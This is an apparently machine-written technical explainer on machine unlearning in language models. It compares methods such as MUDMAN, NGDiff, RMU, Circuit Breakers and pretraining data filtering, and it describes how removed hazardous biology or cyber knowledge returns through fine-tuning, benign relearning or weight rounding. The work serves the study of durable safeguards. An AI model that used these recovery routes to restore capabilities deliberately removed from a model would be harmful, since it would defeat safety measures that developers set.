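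MUDMAN combines normalisation with two other techniques, one of which is meta-learning. It regularly copies the model and trains the copy, called the adversary, to do well on the forget set. It then calculates the unlearning gradient on the adversary but applies it to the main model. The researchers suspect that ordinary unlearning only switches off the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, after which gradients no longer reveal them. Training the adversary would switch those parts back on so that unlearning can continue.

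The other technique, Disruption Masking, compares the unlearning gradient with a running average of gradients from the retain set and sets the unlearning gradient to zero wherever the two have opposite signs. Suppose the normalised unlearning gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the retain gradient is (1, −2). A step of length α against the full unlearning gradient changes the retain loss by about −α(0.6 − 1.6), a rise of α. With the second entry masked, the retain loss instead falls by 0.6α, and the step shortens from α to 0.6α. Signs agree for about half of the weights, so α is an upper limit on the step length.

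A separate experiment tested the effect of normalisation on removing the ability to predict Python code from Pythia-14M, a very small language model. Each run had 600 unlearning passes and 300 relearning passes, and an automatic search tuned the settings for each variant. After relearning, the loss on Python was 4.80 without normalisation and 8.51 with it. The higher loss is better because it means the ability was harder to restore. Uniform guessing over Pythia's vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.8.

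The exact form of normalisation mattered less. Dividing by the length of the whole gradient after masking gave 7.60, and normalising each weight matrix separately gave 7.61. With standard errors of about 0.5, neither is clearly worse than 8.51. Sondej and colleagues still advise against separate normalisation because it can inflate gradients that ought to be small. For example, if one matrix has a gradient of length 1 and another has a gradient of length 0.01, both get steps of the same size.

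The researchers then removed one component at a time on three models with up to a billion parameters. The mask made by far the largest difference and accounted for most of MUDMAN's advantage over TAR, an earlier method that also trains an adversary. Normalisation and meta-learning usually helped, but in some settings removing one of them made no significant difference. On hazardous biology, where accuracy after relearning was 43.5 per cent without unlearning, all three components helped. When the target was a cruel tendency instead of knowledge or a skill, meta-learning didn't help.

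MUDMAN beat TAR by 40 per cent overall, but the comparison left out TAR's opening stage, which adds noise to the model's activations. The reported runs are stable partly because the search rejected any run that raised the loss on retained text by more than 0.05 or, for hazardous biology, lowered MMLU accuracy by more than one point.

### Normalised gradient difference

Gradient difference adds a forget gradient and a retain gradient, so if one becomes much longer it controls the update. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, scale both to length 1 first. Their method, NGDiff, moves the weights against

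$$g = \frac{g_R}{\lVert g_R \rVert} - \frac{g_F}{\lVert g_F \rVert}$$

where $g_R$ and $g_F$ are the gradients of the ordinary next-word loss on the retain set and the forget set. If $g_F$ has length 100,000 and $g_R$ has length 1, plain gradient difference all but ignores the retain set. NGDiff gives them equal weight.

If φ is the angle between the two gradients, then

$$g_R \cdot g = \lVert g_R \rVert(1-\cos\varphi), \qquad g_F \cdot g = -\lVert g_F \rVert(1-\cos\varphi)$$

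The first product is never negative and the second is never positive. A small enough step therefore lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss, unless the gradients point in the same direction. Then g is zero and the weights don't move, which is sensible because any step would affect both sets in the same way. The length of g is $\sqrt{2-2\cos\varphi}$, which is at most 2.

This guarantee holds only for small steps, so the learning rate matters. Every ten steps, NGDiff measures the retain loss at the current weights, one trial step forwards and one trial step backwards. It fits a parabola through the three values and sets the learning rate so that the step reaches the parabola's lowest point. If the losses are 0.52 one step back, 0.50 at the current weights and 0.49 one step forward, the lowest point is 1.5 steps ahead, so the learning rate rises by half. This calculation does not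 use the forget loss. Near a minimum of the retain loss, the chosen step shrinks in proportion to the retain gradient, which slows training even if the forget loss could still rise.

The next table shows results for Phi-1.5 on TOFU with twenty authors to forget. Recall is the overlap with the original text on the forget set, and the retained score is the overlap with true answers about the other authors.

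| Method | Recall, hand-tuned rate | Recall, automatic rate | Retained, hand-tuned rate | Retained, automatic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| NPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NGDiff | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Normalisation alone raises the retained score from 0.31 to 0.61, and the automatic learning rate adds another 0.14. Without normalisation, the automatic learning rate makes gradient difference much worse. NGDiff with a fixed learning rate remains sensitive to the value chosen. At 0.00001 the model didn't forget, and at 0.0001 the retained score fell from 1 to about 0.5.

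NGDiff's retained score varies between models. With the automatic rate, it is 0.996 on Mistral-7B, 0.72 on Llama-2-7B and 0.43 on Falcon-1B. On the news version of MUSE, Bu and colleagues started from their own fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and kept 86 per cent of the original retained score, compared with 76 per cent for the sine adapter. But their model also kept 60 per cent of its score on questions about the articles it was meant to forget, compared with 8 per cent for the sine adapter.

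Bu and colleagues also prove that the minimum of a weighted gradient difference is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model does better on the forget set or the retain set without doing worse on the other. They point out that this guarantee is weak, because a model that remembers everything perfectly is also Pareto optimal. The minimum also may not exist, because the forget loss can increase without bound.

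### Limits on weights, steps and activations

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix, and training changes that matrix by ΔW. The layer's output then changes by at most

$$\lVert \Delta W\,x \rVert \le \lVert \Delta W \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert$$

A bounded adapter gives ‖ΔW‖ a fixed limit, while normalised updates of length α give it a limit of αT, which grows with the number of steps T. If all the steps point the same way, steps of length 0.001 can change the output for an input of length 64 by 64 after 1,000 steps and by 640 after 10,000. If the steps point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and after 1,000 steps the matrix has typically moved by about 0.03, enough to change the output by 2. Forget texts on one subject probably give similar gradients, so a real run is likely to fall between these two cases.

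Limiting the size of each weight update does not guarantee stable training. The gradients in the plain LoRA runs exploded even though AdamW already keeps each weight from moving much further than the learning rate in one step.

Neither kind of limit depends on the length of the activations, which RMU's loss sets directly. The sine adapter's limit is 4,096 whether the original activation has length 5 or 500, although a change of 50 would be ten times the first length and a tenth of the second. A developer could keep the product of the step length and the number of steps small compared with the activations, but would need to measure the activations first.

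Conversely, limiting activations doesn't limit weights. Suppose the first two entries of the input are always equal on the training text. Training could then give them weights of 1,000 and −1,000, and the activations would keep their normal size because the two contributions cancel. On other text where those two entries differ by 0.1, the output would change by 100.

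## Whether a stable run removes the information

A run can keep weights and activations within normal limits and still leave the targeted information in the model. Many bounded forget losses stop producing a gradient once some quantity crosses a threshold, even if the information remains. This may partly explain the margin cliff, since a shrinking gradient left many correct answers only slightly less likely than their competitors.

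An unbounded objective can fail in a different way, by adding a vector so long that the model can barely use the original content. All of the content is still there, and later training that removes the vector will make it usable again. Until then, the vector may also appear in the model's activations on ordinary text and damage the model.

Researchers need a standard for telling whether information has been removed or only hidden. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for cases where the forget set is precisely defined and the resulting model matches one retrained without it. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, and RMU and Circuit Breakers as obfuscation. They note that a model's failure to answer doesn't show that it matches a retrained one, because a retrained model may still get some answers partly right from other knowledge.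 Hazardous knowledge has no exact forget set, so researchers studying it mostly rely on relearning tests and comparisons with models trained on filtered data.

### Forgetting before and after general damage

Sondej and Yang examined whether damage during unlearning predicts how much knowledge returns. They did 50 unlearning runs on Llama-3.1-8B, targeting the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, and followed each with the same relearning test on other facts from the same field. They split each run at the point where loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1 per cent.

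Relearning raised accuracy at most to its level at the split. In an invented example, if accuracy fell from 55 to 40 per cent before the split and to 30 per cent after it, relearning would bring it back to 40 per cent at most. Forgetting achieved without measurable damage survived relearning, which usually reversed the forgetting that came later. This fits Deeb and Roger's earlier results, in which methods allowed to raise retain loss by 5 per cent had almost no lasting effect.

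A model with two weights shows why this might happen. Let the score for a hazardous answer be $w_1 + w_2$, where performance on ordinary text also depends on $w_1$ but only the hazardous fact depends on $w_2$. Both weights start at 1, so the score is 2. Unlearning can halve the score by setting either weight to zero. Setting $w_1$ to zero harms performance on ordinary text, so further training on text that doesn't contain the fact will push $w_1$ back to 1 and the score back to 2. Setting $w_2$ to zero doesn't affect ordinary text, so nothing in the same training pushes $w_2$ back up.

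Sondej and Yang found the 0.1 per cent limit by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held, so the pattern still needs to be tested on new runs. All 50 runs used some version of CIR, their filter for shared components, though with different losses, learning rates and numbers of components. Other methods cause so little forgetting within the limit that the pattern can hardly be tested on them.

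Forgetting late in a run might also look fragile only because accuracy had already reached chance and could fall no further. Sondej and Yang considered this when they let a CIR run continue until loss had risen by 1 per cent and gained little. But the probability that the model would generate the hazardous answers kept falling during that run, so unlearning was still having an effect, though it did not last.

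Low disruption also doesn't guarantee stable activations, since a model could add a very long vector to its activations on hazardous text alone. Sondej and Yang don't report activation norms for the 50 runs. The runs do show that removal can last under a tight limit on general damage, at least when the updates are selective enough to have an effect within that limit.

### Updates that can only shrink

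If large activations can hide information, one possible fix is to forbid training from making anything larger. Sondej and colleagues tried this while developing MUDMAN. They suspected that unlearning sometimes masks a capability by amplifying another behaviour, and they wanted to force it to erase the capability instead.

One rule allowed only updates that moved a weight towards zero. Another blocked any update that would enlarge the activation immediately after the weight, but was not designed to shrink it. Neither removed the information robustly. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* reports that almost all the methods in the project raised the forget loss, but fine-tuning typically restored the ability almost immediately.

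Selective forgetting sometimes requires a weight to grow in magnitude. Suppose an output is $x_1 - 0.2\,x_2$. On ordinary text $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, so the output is 1. On hazardous text both are 1, so the output is 0.8. To bring the hazardous output to zero without changing the ordinary one, training has to move the second weight from −0.2 to −1, which a rule that only lets weights shrink would prevent. Training could instead reduce the first weight from 1 to 0.2, but this would also reduce the ordinary output to 0.2, and relearning tends to repair this kind of damage.

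Smaller activations don't necessarily carry less information either, because the next normalisation cancels a change in length alone.

Sondej and colleagues doubt the rule about weights because a freshly initialised network has many non-zero weights but no abilities. They ran these tests on Pythia-14M, a very small model, with Python code as the forget set. They tested most of the ideas separately, often without the meta-learning that helped elsewhere, so a shrinking rule might still be useful in combination.

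A related idea worked better. Cross-entropy can rise because the correct token's logit falls or because another token's logit grows, so the researchers tried a loss that lowers only the correct token's logit relative to the average of all logits. It sometimes did better than cross-entropy, but not consistently across datasets, and it did much worse on examples of cruelty.

### Distance from the original weights

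*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry about too much restraint. It studies image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain without the forget set for an exact comparison. In the main test, a ResNet-18 network had to forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A model never trained on these pictures classifies just under half of them correctly.

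After unlearning with several common methods, including Circuit Breakers, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was also near 50 per cent. Further training on the retain set raised it to nearly 100 per cent, although that set contained none of the forgotten pictures. The same training left the retrained model at about 50 per cent, so the unlearned models must have kept information about the pictures. TAR, a method designed to resist relearning, added no protection in these tests. The researchers could detect the effect only with unusual pictures, because a retrained model classifies typical ones correctly anyway.

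The methods that resisted best had moved furthest from the original weights, as measured by

$$D = \lVert \theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}} \rVert$$

Siddiqui and colleagues also mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions. They found a barrier, a range of mixtures with high loss, between the original and the retrained model, but none for the methods that were easiest to reverse. Distance from the original weights predicted resistance to reversal better than the presence of a barrier did. A method that deliberately built a barrier while staying fairly close to the original weights resisted reversal less well than methods that moved far away.

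They then designed methods to increase the distance. One adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the model by training on the retain set. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise alone moves it a distance of about 67. Another method minimises the retain loss while directly maximising D. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods.

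D can grow without limit, so maximising it is an unbounded objective, like gradient ascent, except that the growth is in the weights and the retain loss acts on every step. The methods that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures, so durability traded off against general performance in these experiments.

Part of the measured resistance to relearning might come from the scale of the weights rather than from removal of the information. ResNets use batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of the weights before it, much as RMSNorm cancels the length of an activation. Doubling those weights moves the model a long way in weight space without changing its output. It also slows relearning, because a step of a given size then changes the direction of the weights by half as much. The objective that maximises distance could therefore increase resistance by enlarging these weights.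 Random noise also changes the direction of the weights, so scale is a less likely explanation for that method.

### Does distance matter in language models?

If the vision result carries over to language models, it would count against methods that keep the weights close to their starting point. The clearer examples are short runs with small normalised steps and runs that stop at the first sign of damage. It would apply less clearly to the sine adapter, whose limit is so loose that it barely constrains distance, and to RMU, which limits an activation without directly limiting the weights.

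In language models, rounding the weights can undo small changes. Siddiqui and colleagues cite earlier work in which storing an unlearned model's weights at lower precision was enough to bring knowledge back. For example, if weights are rounded to the nearest 0.01, 0.031 and 0.034 both become 0.03, and a change of 0.003 disappears. The image classifiers they tested didn't have this problem. They attribute the difference to language models having so many more weights that each one changes very little during unlearning.

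*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) studies relearning in language models and argues that which weights change matters more than distance. A large distance can falsely suggest durability if the changes fall on weights needed for retained text, and a change to weights that matter mainly for the forget set can be durable even when the distance is small. The paper proposes a score that measures how much an update targets the forget-set weights and spares those needed for retained text.

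In the two-weight example, setting $w_1$ to −9 moves the model a distance of 10 and lowers the hazardous score from 2 to −8, but training on ordinary text undoes all of it. Setting $w_2$ to zero moves the model a distance of only 1, and the change lasts. CIR's results on hazardous knowledge also suggest that a selective method can make forgetting durable without the general damage that came with large distances in the vision tests, although Sondej and Yang don't report how far the weights moved.

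Moving the weights far may still make sense when a developer can't identify the right ones to change. A commenter on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* expects random noise to be more promising for high-stakes uses, where developers don't know in advance how someone will try to restore the knowledge. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would be about as large as a typical weight in many language models, so repairing the model would take a lot of training. Sondej and Yang argue that repairing damaged pretrained weights generally takes too much compute, and that it's better to avoid the damage.

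The results of relearning tests also depend on the text used for retraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes recovery after training on harmless text largely to sentence structure that resembles the unlearned text. This would fit the overlap between facts about Paris and Madrid, which can be stated in nearly the same words. Two studies could therefore get different recovery rates from the same unlearned model because their harmless texts differ in sentence structure.

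### Testing what the activations still contain

Researchers can also look for the information without retraining the model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds that activations before and after unlearning point in nearly the same direction through the first two thirds of the layers and diverge sharply only in the last third. The paper concludes that unlearning mainly changes how the model turns its knowledge into output. But a single fact may occupy a tiny part of an activation, so a cosine similarity close to 1 doesn't prove that the fact is still there.

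Activation patching tests this more directly, by moving activations from one model into another. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses it to calculate an "Unlearning Depth Score" with three models: the original, which was trained on the forget set; a retrained model, which was trained without it; and the unlearned model.

Each test gives the original model a question and its correct answer, and records the log-probability of the words that contain the fact. The researchers then replace the residual stream at one layer, at the positions where the model predicts those words, with the retrained model's activations. Let $d_\ell$ be the resulting fall in average log-probability at layer ℓ. They repeat the test with the unlearned model's activations to get a second fall, $u_\ell$. The score for one fact is

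$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell d_\ell \, r_\ell}{\sum_\ell d_\ell}, \qquad r_\ell = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{u_\ell}{d_\ell}\right)\right)$$

where the sums cover only layers with $d_\ell$ above 0.05. A score of 0 means that the unlearned model's activations still support the answer fully, and 1 means that they support it no better than the retrained model's.

For one fact, that an invented author writes historical fiction, the fall at layer 13 was 1.299 with the retrained model's activations and 0.299 with those of a model trained to prefer "I don't know". The original model's average probability for each token dropped to 27 per cent of its usual value in the first case and 74 per cent in the second. The second fall was 0.23 times the first, and the score over all layers was 0.21.

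The same fact scored 0.80 with the logit lens, an older technique that multiplies activations from the middle of the network directly by the output matrix. This method can miss information that has moved to different directions. Patching runs the activation through the original model's remaining layers, which could still use most of the information.

Lee and colleagues checked the score on Llama models of three sizes. At the smallest size, 1 billion parameters, a model that had missed half of the forgotten authors scored 0.50. They then tested 150 unlearned versions of the smallest model, each meant to forget twenty TOFU authors. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models that had trained on the forget set from models that hadn't. The table gives the depth for each method's best configuration, chosen by a score that combined forgetting, privacy and general performance, but not depth.

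| Method | What training does to the forget answers | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Matches probabilities with the correct logit lowered | 0.87 |
| AltPO | Prefers plausible alternative answers | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | Suppresses answers without a reference model | 0.74 |
| IdkDPO | Prefers "I don't know" to the correct answer | 0.69 |
| RMU | Moves activations to a fixed random target | 0.67 |
| NPO | Suppresses answers with a fading push | 0.62 |
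| Gradient difference | Raises the loss without limit | 0.52 |
| IdkNLL | Trains the reply "I don't know" | 0.25 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO score above 0.77. Gradient difference, which never stops pushing, scores lower than NPO, whose push fades, and UNDIAL, whose target is finite. So on this measure, an unlimited push doesn't remove more of the information. Simple refusal training leaves most of it in place. In one model trained this way, yes-or-no facts scored 0.62 but every other type of fact scored below 0.05, perhaps because "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes".

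However, the strength of training matters. When Lee and colleagues also used depth to choose the configuration, the best learning rate for NPO rose from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and its depth rose by about 0.20. A higher rate normally moves the weights further, so this weakly supports the distance result in language models.

UNDIAL's high score is harder to interpret because Yin and colleagues found that UNDIAL left the correct answer almost level with the strongest alternative. The two studies may have used different settings. UNDIAL's outputs here were also easy to distinguish from the retrained model's, with a privacy score of only 0.09 out of 1.

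The depth score also can't distinguish erased information from information that is still present but obscured. If unlearning adds a vector 100 times as long as the original content, the original model will lose the answer when it receives that activation, just as the unlearned model does. The score will be close to 1 even though the vector still contains the content. The cap at 1 hides any further damage, and Lee and colleagues advise checking general performance alongside the score. A low score is therefore good evidence that information remains, but a high score is weaker evidence that it has gone.

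All these depth scores come from TOFU, which tests invented facts that the models learned by fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) finds that, in models that handle images and text, such facts collapse much faster during unlearning than knowledge from pretraining does. Depth scores could well be lower for knowledge from pretraining, such as hazardous biology.

### Models that never learned it

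Unlearning knowledge from pretraining can be compared with filtering that knowledge out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models kept their general abilities and resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The researchers say that other developers' safeguards, which are applied to finished models, typically fail within several hundred steps.

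Before any relearning, Circuit Breakers looked about as good as filtering. It did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model had to judge each answer separately. But after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, the effect of Circuit Breakers quickly faded, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. That text can't have taught the missing facts, so most of them must still have been in the weights.

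Another test gave the models a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models used it to answer well, as expected of models that lack only the facts. Circuit Breakers made models worse at using such a passage, which suggests that the method disrupts how models process a subject more than it deletes facts about it. Filtering and Circuit Breakers worked best together, but no combination withstood relearning and a helpful passage at the same time.

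In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add gradient ascent to pretraining. They remove the fifth of the training text that is most medical, then take one ascent step on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. They measure resistance to relearning by counting the tokens of medical papers a model must train on before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. Changes in loss are measured before any relearning, relative to the unfiltered model.

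| Training | General loss | Loss on medical questions | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | −0.02 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | +0.06 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +0.06 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with ascent during pretraining | +0.01 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU raised the loss on medical questions the most, but a small amount of training undid the effect. Ascent during pretraining was about 20 times as durable as filtering alone, though only three times as durable in the smallest models. It did little general damage, even though its forget loss has no lower bound. The ordinary training steps between the ascent steps probably keep it under control while the rest of the model is still forming and can adjust.

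The token counts are far below the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, but the measures differ. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning many facts.

A model trained on data with whole documents filtered out gives a rough estimate of how long it takes to learn material that a model has mostly never seen. Missing information alone can't explain why another model takes 20 times as long as that, so the ascent steps must also have made medical text harder to learn. Slow relearning can therefore mean that the information is absent, that something obstructs learning, or both.
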